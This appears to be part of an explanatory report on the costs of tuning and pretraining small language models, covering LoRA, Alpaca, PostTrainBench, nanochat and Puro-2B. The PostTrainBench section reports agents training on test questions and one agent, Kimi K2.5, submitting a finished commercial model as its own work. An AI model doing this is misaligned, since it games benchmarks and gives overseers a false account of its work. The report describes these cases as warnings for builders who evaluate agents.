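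The cost rises by more than that because generating text uses a GPU inefficiently. The model produces each answer one token at a time, and the GPU has to fetch the weights from memory at every step. If the GPU reaches only 5% of its top speed during generation, generating the answers takes 6.7 hours and the whole run takes about ten hours, for $28. With reasoning answers of 8,000 tokens, the run would take about 160 hours and cost $440.

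These figures assume that judging is nearly free, as it is when a program checks the answers. A downloaded reward model the size of the student would add less than an hour to the shorter run. But having Claude Fable 5 read all the rollouts, at $10 per million input tokens, would cost $2,000 for input alone. An online run can therefore be cheaper than an offline one with bought answers, or far more expensive, depending on how the answers are judged.

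### Memory and LoRA

Even a cheap training run has to fit in the GPU's memory. In a common setup, full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which it should change), four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. The 3-billion-parameter model therefore needs 48 gigabytes and fits on an 80-gigabyte H100, but an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 gigabytes and doesn't fit. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as running the same model.

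*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $N$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $N$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. The number $r$, the *rank*, sets the size of the addition. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million weights, and at rank 16 its $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Only these need gradients and running averages.

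Quantized LoRA, or *QLoRA*, reduces memory further by storing each frozen weight in four bits instead of 16. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and used it to tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA into Guanaco on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. The table gives estimates of the memory needed for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with LoRA at rank 32 on every layer.

| Method | Original weights | Everything else that training updates or stores | Total |
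|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 GB | 112 GB | 128 GB |
| LoRA | 16 GB | 1.4 GB | 17.4 GB |
| Quantized LoRA | 4 GB | 1.4 GB | 5.4 GB |

Training also needs memory for intermediate results, and longer examples need more of it. Even so, a good gaming computer can tune such a model with quantized LoRA.

LoRA also takes slightly more than two-thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning, because it doesn't calculate changes to the original weights. In the worked example this cuts the cost by about 80 cents, so saving memory is the better reason to use LoRA.

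### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same final loss. On larger datasets, low-rank LoRA kept up at first and then fell behind, apparently because the added matrices had reached their capacity.

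The number of LoRA parameters a dataset needs can be roughly estimated from its size. Language models typically have a loss of around one bit per token, so memorizing 25 million tokens takes at most 25 million bits. Earlier research cited by Thinking Machines found that a network can store about two bits per parameter, so 12.5 million added parameters should be enough. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, LoRA adds about 3 million parameters at rank 1, so rank 5 would be enough. The 580 million tokens of reasoning data would need a rank of about 100. These are upper limits, because a student model doesn't have to memorize its examples to learn from them.

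Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity. A rollout with a single reward conveys about one bit, however long it is. One of the company's runs used 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

The settings matter, however. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in very short runs. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. Many people followed the original LoRA paper and added matrices only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. That worked clearly worse than adding them to the other large layers, even with the same number of trainable parameters. A builder who copies the settings of a full fine-tuning run might wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

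For instruction tuning, the company measured loss and did not test how the models answered, so the two methods could still differ in ways users would notice. The company also sells a training service that uses LoRA. But mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found the same match on small datasets with Qwen3-4B, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to repeat the experiments with free software.

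### Alpaca's $600

The best-known account of a cheap replication came from Stanford in March 2023. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, in *Alpaca*, listed two expenses:

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| 52,000 instructions and answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | under $500 |
| Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for 3 hours on 8 A100 GPUs | under $100 |

The Stanford Alpaca team started from Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks and simplified its pipeline, which brought the cost of generating data below one cent per example. Generating the data still cost more than training the model.

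Both items would be cheaper now. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives October 2026 prices of up to $1.38 an hour for an A100, an older GPU than the H100. At that rate, Alpaca's 24 GPU-hours would cost $33. The Stanford team noted that its initial run was inefficient, and Chen and colleagues needed about five GPU-hours to train the same model on the same data for AlpaGasus. $500 now buys about 144 million tokens from the DeepSeek model, enough to answer each of Alpaca's instructions with about 2,700 tokens.

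The five students on the Alpaca team compared its answers with text-davinci-003's on test tasks from Self-Instruct's developers, without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, which surprised the team because the model was so small. With only 179 comparisons, though, its true win rate could lie anywhere between 43% and 58%. The judges had also built the model, and the test included no follow-up questions.

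Taori and colleagues described their evaluation as preliminary and acknowledged that it might be too small and too narrow. Alpaca hallucinated often, even compared with text-davinci-003, the model that generated its training data. It gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which was the capital only until 1974, and it produced fluent misinformation on request. Its answers were shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were short.

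Alpaca's developers also considered it unfit for general use because they had not designed adequate safety measures. They used a content filter on the public demo but later shut the demo down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacy. Alpaca's license covered only academic research. LLaMA's own license ruled out commercial use, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competitors. A builder who buys answers from a teacher model today should check its terms first.

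### Zephyr and free data

Later in 2023, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face added preference training without buying data, since both datasets they used were free to download. For *Zephyr*, they started from Mistral 7B, a stronger base model than LLaMA. They tuned it on about 200,000 ChatGPT-written dialogues from UltraChat, then ran DPO on pairs of responses from UltraFeedback that GPT-4 had rated.

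Zephyr's training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s. At $1.38 per GPU-hour, each run would cost $44 to $88. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers, compared with 6.86 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. But the team found that Zephyr still lagged in mathematics and coding.

Zephyr was cheap to build because it used datasets that earlier builders had already paid for and published. A builder who had to buy UltraFeedback's ratings again would pay much more for them than for the training.

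### Reinforcement learning for $30 and $4,500

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, several small teams tried to reproduce its reinforcement learning. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released *TinyZero*, which cost under $30. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can instantly check an answer, such as 20 + 3 × 5 for making 35 from 3, 5 and 20.

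TinyZero spent $30 training a model to play a number game. The model learned to try combinations, check them and start again, with no examples of such reasoning to imitate. A version with half a billion parameters only learned to guess. TinyZero is a convincing small-scale demonstration that a model can learn to reason this way, but it produced a model skilled at one game rather than an assistant.

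The following month, another Berkeley group released *DeepScaleR*, a model for competition mathematics. The group started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning and trained it further with GRPO on about 40,000 problems. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. The run took 3,800 A100-hours, which the team priced at about $4,500.

Most of the saving came from limiting the length of the answers. The DeepScaleR team allowed 8,000 tokens at first, then 16,000 and finally 24,000. It estimated that a run on the scale of DeepSeek's, with long answers from the start, would have taken at least 70,000 A100-hours. DeepScaleR's price works out at $1.18 per GPU-hour, so the same run would cost slightly more at the October 2026 rate that Mills gives than it did in early 2025. Answers from a teacher of a given quality have become much cheaper since Alpaca,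 but builders can't count on GPU-hours becoming cheaper too.

### What Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 spent

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI has documented much larger projects. For Tülu 3 (2024), the final round of instruction tuning took six hours on 32 H100s for the 8-billion-parameter model and 50 hours on 64 H100s for the 70-billion-parameter model. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $530 and $8,800. A small builder could still afford the smaller run, but the $530 covers only one stage of the recipe and none of the experiments that led to it.

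Reinforcement learning on long reasoning puts such projects beyond a small budget. The institute extended an existing reinforcement-learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce version 3.1 of Olmo 3, its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. That extension alone took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $310,000 at October's H100 price, roughly 70 times the reported cost of DeepScaleR's whole run.

### Leaving the work to an agent

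All these teams chose their own data and settings. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can do this with ten hours on a single H100. The agent receives a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and a benchmark on which to improve it. It gets no training data or starter code, but it can search the web, download datasets and write its own programs. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 tasks.

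The GPU costs up to $30 per task, or about $840 for all 28. Fees for using the agents, apparently also for all 28 tasks, ranged from under $35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to $600–$750 for Claude Opus 4.6. Tuning one model therefore costs between $30 and $60.

In March 2026 the best agent, Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained base models averaged 7.5%, and the official assistants their developers had made from them averaged 51.1%. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2% by November, and introduces a system of several cooperating agents that scored 39.0%. The table gives averages over the four base models. BFCL tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, and HealthBench tests medical advice.

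| Test | Base models | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Arena-Hard (writing) | 1.3% | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| BFCL | 1.5% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| GPQA | 8.5% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| GSM8K | 20.4% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| HealthBench (easy) | 9.5% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
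| Weighted average | 7.5% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

The base models often knew the answer but gave it in the wrong form, so their scores make the progress look larger than it is. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, they averaged 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach around 30% mostly by fixing problems such as answer format, so the November results probably include some real gains in ability.

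Each official assistant also has to do well on all seven tests and at everything else people ask of it, while an agent tunes a separate model for each test. This helps explain how an agent could bring Google's Gemma 3 to 89% on BFCL when Google's own version scored 67%.

Given complete freedom, the agents nearly always chose instruction tuning. In the March tests, only Claude models tried GRPO, always after a round of instruction tuning, and just one run used DPO. *TrainExplorer* is meant to counter this tendency. It first picks possible strategies from a library of over 300 papers, then changes one part of the recipe at a time to see what helped. With the smallest base model, the average was 37.8% with both the library and the one-change rule, 34.2% when it could change several things at once, and 32.5% without the library.

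### One model for six tests

A small builder usually wants one model that can do several things. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 hours on one GPU to improve a single model on six of the PostTrainBench tests together.

The SRO method first has a language model list datasets, ways of rewriting them, mixing proportions and training settings. It then proposes several complete recipes from this list. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, picks the recipe most likely to improve the balance of scores. The program trains with that recipe, records the scores and repeats the process. If a recipe produces useful new data, that data is added to the list.

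SRO achieved its best result on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, raising the average score from 18.1% to 53.8%. The strongest rival method reached 40.8%, and Alibaba's official version reached 69.5%. With the same agent and the 1.7-billion-parameter model, SRO scored 45.3% and its closest rival 45.1%, so SRO's advantage is not reliable.

The remaining gap to the official model varied widely by benchmark. SRO's 4-billion-parameter model came within a point of it on BFCL and slightly beat it on HumanEval, but scored 3.3% on AIME 2025, where the official model scored 53.3%. None of these runs reached reinforcement learning before time ran out. Twenty hours of instruction tuning can evidently teach a small model to call functions and write short programs, but competition mathematics needs much more.

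Finding the right data improved results more than adjusting the settings. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the data at 5,000 GSM8K training problems and searched only for the best settings, and the larger model scored 74.8% on GSM8K. It scored 87.6% when SRO could also choose and generate data.

These scores are probably a little too high. SRO tested every recipe on half of each benchmark's questions (about a fifth for HealthBench), kept the best-scoring model, and reported its score on the full set, which includes the questions used to choose it. Some of the model's lead on those questions will have been luck. A builder should set aside some questions for the final score and not use them to choose the model.

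### What the prices leave out

A published price normally covers one successful run, not the failed attempts before it. According to the log of one PostTrainBench task, Claude Opus 4.5 began training Gemma 3 on about 203,000 coding examples. The run took up nearly six of the agent's ten hours before hitting a time limit 38% of the way through, and it produced no usable model. The agent started again with 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, trained once more on 30,000 and finished with 37.3% on HumanEval. The failed run used only about $16 of GPU time, but a builder who budgets for a single run will overspend at the first mistake.

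Finding a good recipe costs far more than following one. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 task sources for OpenThoughts-Agent, using 160 GPU-hours for each. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that comparison alone would cost about $42,000. The best source is now free to use, which is a good reason to copy a published recipe and change as little as possible.

Testing can also cost more than training. Alpaca's builders judged its answers themselves for free, and SRO's 20 hours exclude the final evaluation. Paid human evaluations helped make Scheurer and colleagues' experiment so expensive. Automatic tests are much cheaper, but builders who leave the work to an agent also have to check how it got its score. In the March version of PostTrainBench, a language model that audited the runs raised 23 flags for test questions in the training data. Twelve came from the 84 runs by Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent.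 Another agent, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to tune a Qwen model and submitted Alibaba's finished assistant as its own work.

None of these accounts include salaries. At an assumed $100 an hour, a week of an engineer's time costs $4,000, as much as 1,460 hours on an H100. Labor would have been the largest expense for most of these projects if it had been billed. The accounts also exclude the cost of training the base models, which Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google had already paid. DeepScaleR benefited from additional earlier training, because its starting model had already learned to reason from R1.

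## The cost of training a small assistant from scratch

Since October 2025, several small projects have published what it cost them to train their own base models.

### nanochat

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released nanochat in October 2025. It is about 8,000 lines of code that take a user from raw text to a working chatbot. The default run uses eight rented H100s for four hours at $24 an hour, so it costs about $100. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, lists the data for each stage of this model, which has 561 million parameters:

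| Stage | Data |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 24 gigabytes of FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value |
| "Midtraining" | 460,000 conversations from SmolTalk, 100,000 multiple-choice questions, 8,000 GSM8K problems |
| Instruction tuning | 10,000 conversations from SmolTalk, 8,000 GSM8K problems, 3,400 school science questions |

A fourth stage, reinforcement learning, is optional. SmolTalk is a Hugging Face collection of mostly synthetic conversations, many of which a large Llama model generated using the Magpie method. So nanochat has its own base model but still learns to converse from another model's output.

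The resulting model is weak. When Willison asked a copy of it to tell him about dogs, it gave a fluent, friendly answer in which it falsely claimed to be a vet who had worked with more than 1,000 of them. According to the README of nanochat, the model scored 31.5% on MMLU after instruction tuning, where guessing gives 25%. It solved 4.6% of GSM8K's test problems, although it had trained on the 8,000 practice problems in two stages, and reinforcement learning raised this to 7.6%. In PostTrainBench, where tuning one model cost between $30 and $60, the agent GPT-5.6 Sol brought released base models to an average of 69.5% on GSM8K.

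The model's ability is limited mainly because $100 buys little computing. The project's documentation on Mintlify puts the amount at about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations and compares the model's ability to a kindergartner's. OpenAI used about ten times as much computing for InstructGPT's instruction tuning alone. Karpathy also trained a larger version, with 1.9 billion parameters, on 38 billion tokens, which took 33 hours and cost about $800. According to the project's README, this version still falls far short of models like GPT-5.

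### GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy then focused on making pretraining cheaper. His target was GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in 2019. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) puts its original training cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. On January 29, 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold per year.

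Karpathy attributes the saving to better chips, software, training algorithms and data. The contribution of the data is hard to interpret because many of the tests use schoolbook-style questions, and FineWeb-Edu consists of pages that resemble schoolbooks. Part of the saving may therefore come from training on text that suits the tests.

Other people can submit faster runs to nanochat's public leaderboard. A later version of the project's README shows the record falling to 2.76 hours within a week. The latest entry in RepoPilot's summary of the project, dated March 14, 2026, is 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly rate. The improvements came from less precise arithmetic, larger batches, a switch to NVIDIA's ClimbMix dataset, and changes labeled "autoresearch", which apparently came from an automated search. These times cover only pretraining, not the stages that turn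 the model into a chatbot.

### What CORE measures

The leaderboard uses a score called CORE, from a research project on training data named DCLM. CORE combines 22 tests of things like school science, common sense and reading comprehension. Each test's accuracy $a_i$ is rescaled using the accuracy $g_i$ that guessing would give, and CORE is the average:

$$\text{CORE} = \frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\frac{a_i - g_i}{1 - g_i}$$

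On a test with four options per question, guessing gets 25%, so a model that gets 40% has covered 15 of the 75 percentage points between guessing and a perfect score, which counts as 0.2. GPT-2's CORE score is 0.2565, about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect. The score is somewhat noisy, so the leaderboard's rules on Mintlify also call for contestants to report their model's loss on unseen text.

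CORE tests base models, so its scores show little about alignment. It doesn't test whether a model follows instructions, admits ignorance or refuses a dangerous request. For many questions, a program only compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. A base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions can still score well. The score does give some idea of how much knowledge the model has for instruction tuning to build on.

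### A larger model for $998

In September 2026 an individual developer spent about ten times nanochat's original budget on a base model. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes the model, which has 3.848 billion parameters and was trained on 65.3 billion tokens in 43 hours on eight B200s, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100.

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations for this run. Over 344 GPU-hours, that is 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each GPU, a little over half of a B200's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That speed is high but achievable, so the figures are consistent. The price is $2.90 per GPU-hour.

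Vergnes compares the model with the larger nanochat, which scored 0.310 on CORE. He lists that model at about 1 billion parameters and about $1,000, but nanochat's README gives 1.9 billion and $800. By the README's figures, Vergnes got about 3.5 times as much computing for 25% more money. Karpathy had paid $3 an hour for each of his slower H100s, so much of the improvement comes from cheaper computing rather than a better recipe. The recipe also made some difference, since an $820 version trained on 57.3 billion tokens, with a context of 1,024 tokens instead of the final model's 2,048, scored 0.338.

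Vergnes's $998 paid for pretraining. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a model that a group both pretrained and instruction-tuned. The model is a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, here 0.34 billion out of 2.7 billion. The members took turns training it on one rented GPU at a time, an approach open to people without a cluster, and spent between $180 and $260 in total. The run used 5.4 billion training tokens and needed only about a quarter of nanochat's computing, but it cost roughly twice as much.

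### Puro-2B

None of these models comes close to the small base models that companies give away. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) got much closer in *Puro-2B*. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 21 times as many as Vergnes used, and put the cost at $6,891. That is more text than a model of this size needs for the best return on computing, but it produces a compact model that is cheap to run.

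The team, mostly from Tsinghua University, used RTX 5090 gaming cards. The first phase took ten days on 24 cards. The second, which had more mathematics and code in its data, took seven days on 96. The table shows average scores on the team's 15 tests and its estimates of the cost of repeating each model's pretraining.

| Model | Math and code | Reasoning and knowledge | All 15 tests | Estimated cost |
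|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.4 | 60.5 | 52.2 | $1,495,000 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 40.3 | 60.5 | 55.1 | $84,302 |
| Puro-2B | 43.5 | 63.0 | 57.8 | $6,891 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.5 | 65.5 | 60.7 | $216,776 |
| Falcon-H1-Deep-1.5B | 47.7 | 69.3 | 63.5 | $36,364 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 59.0 | 68.4 | 65.9 | $718,848 |

The paper's abstract rounds the Llama figure up to "over $1.5M". That estimate and the one for SmolLM3 are based on published GPU use. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 384 H100s for 24 days, or 221,184 GPU-hours at $3.25 each. The estimates for the two Qwen models and Falcon are based on token counts and are rougher.

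Puro-2B's cost is not directly comparable with the others, because Luo and colleagues priced their own cards at $0.31 an hour by spreading the cost of hardware and electricity over five years. Public rentals of the card are scarce because Nvidia's license restricts its use in data centers. A server with eight cards costs them about $1,763 a month, so the 12 servers of the second phase would cost about $1.27 million over five years. The run is cheap only for someone who has such a cluster and keeps it busy. An investment firm provided computing for this one.

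Puro-2B would cost about $22,000 if estimated from its token count at H100 prices, as for the Qwen models. That is still a quarter of the estimate for Qwen2-1.5B, so the recipe is efficient. But Falcon-H1-Deep scored almost six points higher for an estimated $36,364, so Puro-2B's lead in efficiency looks much smaller than its headline price suggests.

The $6,891 also leaves out data preparation, trial runs, failures, instruction tuning and salaries. Failures are expensive at this scale. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* says the SmolLM3 team restarted a run after 1 trillion tokens. At the rate Luo and colleagues assume, those tokens alone would have cost about $64,000.

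### What more money buys

To see how the score depends on spending, Luo and colleagues repeated the second phase with five different budgets and fitted a curve:

$$P = a + b\log_2(C - C_1)$$

Here $P$ is the average score on the 15 tests, $C$ is the total cost, and $C_1$ is the cost of the first phase, fixed at $1,840. Each time spending on the second phase doubles, the score rises by $b$ points. The team's figures imply that $b$ is about 0.9.

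The cheaper model in the paper's title cost $4,370 and averaged 55.5, just ahead of Qwen2-1.5B's 55.1. Puro-2B is 2.9 points behind Qwen2.5-1.5B. Closing that gap would take more than three further doublings of the cost, to around $50,000 in total, if the curve held that far. It may not, since it rests on five single runs. According to the model card, thu-pacman's *Puro 2B Base*, the fit has no uncertainty interval. The scores may also be slightly too high, because nobody has searched all of the training data for test questions.

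### When a new base model is worth the money

Training from scratch makes little sense for someone who just wants a good assistant, because Qwen2.5-1.5B is free to download, beats Puro-2B and can be tuned for a few dollars. There are other reasons to pay for pretraining.

One reason to train from scratch is control over the data. A builder who has assembled the training text can search it for test questions, leave out private or copyrighted material, or concentrate on a neglected language. This is impossible with most released models, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data.

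Training from scratch also avoids license restrictions inherited from a base model, such as LLaMA's ban on commercial use. This matters less now that several good base models, including Puro-2B, have permissive licenses. Restrictions on the data still apply. Puro-2B's training data remains under the licenses of its sources, some of which are restrictive, and a teacher model's terms still cover the answers it generates.

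The best reason to train a small assistant from scratch is probably research. According to LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all of its abilities during pretraining. Testing this properly means changing the pretraining and keeping the tuning the same, which is the reverse of the experiments described so far.

In a small-scale comparison, Luo and colleagues trained two versions of Puro-2B that had the same first phase and used the same data in the second. They trained one version on the second-phase data in random order while lowering the learning rate. For the other, they generally put better-rated text later, kept the learning rate constant near the end, and averaged the weights of six late checkpoints (saved copies of the model) to produce the final model. They then instruction-tuned each version identically in three separate runs with different random seeds.

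After tuning based on GSM8K's practice problems, the shuffled version averaged 66.9% on that test and the ordered version 68.7%. The ordered version also led after a longer round of tuning on mathematics and code, by 76.1% to 74.1%. After tuning on Tülu 3's broad mixture of instructions, it led by an average of 1.2 points over the 15 tests, though it did better on only ten of them. On IFEval it led by 1.4 points.

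So a choice made in pretraining can still be visible after tuning. The experiment can't show which choice mattered, because the order of the data, the learning rate and the averaging all changed together. The team ran the tuning with three seeds but did only one pretraining run of each kind. The experiment is also thin evidence about alignment, because IFEval was the only test of how the models behave toward a user, and the team did not measure honesty or refusals.

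Other researchers can run better versions of this experiment without paying for the first training phase again, because the Puro-2B team has released its data, its code and the model from the end of that phase. Running the shortest second phase from that model, about 60 billion tokens, would cost about $320 at the team's rate or about $1,000 on rented H100s. A researcher could add or remove one kind of text in the second phase, then tune the resulting models identically.

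Many questions can be studied without even doing that. On November 30, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, a suite of five open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes the training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can tune the same model at different points in its pretraining and compare the results. The largest model was trained on less than half as many tokens as SmolLM3-3B and averages 56.5 on Ai2's own tests, compared with 56.7 for SmolLM3-3B.

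Ai2 pretrained the smallest model in about a day on eight B300 GPUs and the largest in a week on 128. Even at the $2.90 per GPU-hour that Vergnes paid for older chips, the runs would cost about $560 and $62,000. A small lab could therefore repeat the smallest run with different data, but would have to use the largest model as released.

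## How closely imitators match their teachers

Alpaca's near-tie with text-davinci-003 suggested that a model built for a few hundred dollars could match a commercial one. Other teams soon reported similar results, and Vicuna's developers estimated that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own models to imitate ChatGPT.

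### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

The team collected its training data for free, since people had already posted many of ChatGPT's answers online. It used about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. The team trained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens.

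About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated around 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. More training data hardly changed the ratings, but a larger base model raised them.

However, the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on the benchmarks MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions. Natural Questions tests facts about people and things with Wikipedia pages. The team also trained LLaMA on 6,000 short trivia questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of that test. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

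| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's trivia questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on the trivia set closed 5 points of the 14-point gap between the smaller LLaMA and ChatGPT, and 7 points of the 11-point gap for the larger LLaMA. Answer format probably explains part of both changes. The test only accepts an exact match with a short reference answer, so a chatty reply can fail even if it contains the right name, and training on the trivia set made the model's answers brief. The copies may therefore have lost less knowledge than the fall from 17 to 10 suggests, but there is no evidence that they learned new facts from the conversations.

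The imitators learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, about as often as a second answer from ChatGPT (83%). GPT-4 judged that 57% of the original LLaMA's answers had an authoritative tone. After training on only 20 million tokens, 99% did.

One prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. REINFORCE adjusts a policy according to the total reward of each attempt, which depends heavily on luck. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and so makes the adjustments less erratic. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly. The copy's answer had the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but it said that REINFORCE uses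 a separate critic for each action, when in fact REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker who has never studied the subject can only judge the two answers by how they sound.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that builders would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. They tested only instruction tuning with fairly simple ways of collecting data, and they note that reinforcement learning or a more careful choice of questions might do better.

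### What reasoning data changed

By 2025, imitation was producing large gains in measured ability. The best-known student models were trained on a teacher's full reasoning. In OpenThoughts, for example, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 15% to 69%. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes a team that trained on 3.2 million solutions to 540,000 mathematics problems and won the second progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad.

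The amount of text can't be the whole explanation. One of the OpenThoughts experiments used about 139 million tokens, slightly fewer than the largest imitator of ChatGPT was trained on. But the OpenThoughts data covered only a few related skills, much like the trivia set, whereas the ChatGPT conversations covered everything that people ask about. The OpenThoughts data also included the working as well as the answer, and the students were base or chat models that had already been trained on far more mathematics and code than LLaMA. Dataset builders can also check mathematical answers against a key, and a confident tone doesn't raise the score on a test graded that way.

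In reasoning, style is also harder to separate from ability. According to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a student of DeepSeek-R1 used logical connectors and human-sounding phrases about as often as R1 did. Copying such phrases would not make an essay more accurate, but a student that copies the habit of rechecking sums may catch its own mistakes. It may also recheck when doing so is harmful. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models explored and verified more than their base models but also overthought more. This could lower their scores on MATH500 while raising them on a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small students that copy the form of long reasoning without its logic.

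In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what a student learns about reasoning from what it learns about the subject. They improved a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, then trained the original model on the improved version's correct answers. The original model's score on MATH500 rose from 62.6% to 74.2%, almost level with its teacher's 74.8%. Training it on its own correct answers raised its score to only 63.4%.

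They also asked whether imitation lets a student solve problems that were previously beyond it. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so it probably can't solve a problem that it fails all 256 times. When Kim and colleagues trained a student only on problems it could already solve occasionally, it became more accurate, but the range of problems it could solve did not grow meaningfully. That range did grow for a student that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 of R1's answers, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the new knowledge in those answers. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek's student also had much more data of every kind.

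### Factual knowledge is still hard to copy

The 2023 finding has held up best for facts. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five students that had learned to reason only from a teacher's examples. The table gives their average accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions that the models answered from memory.

| Student | Before | After |
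|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 35.2% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 34.2% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 48.0% | 46.0% |

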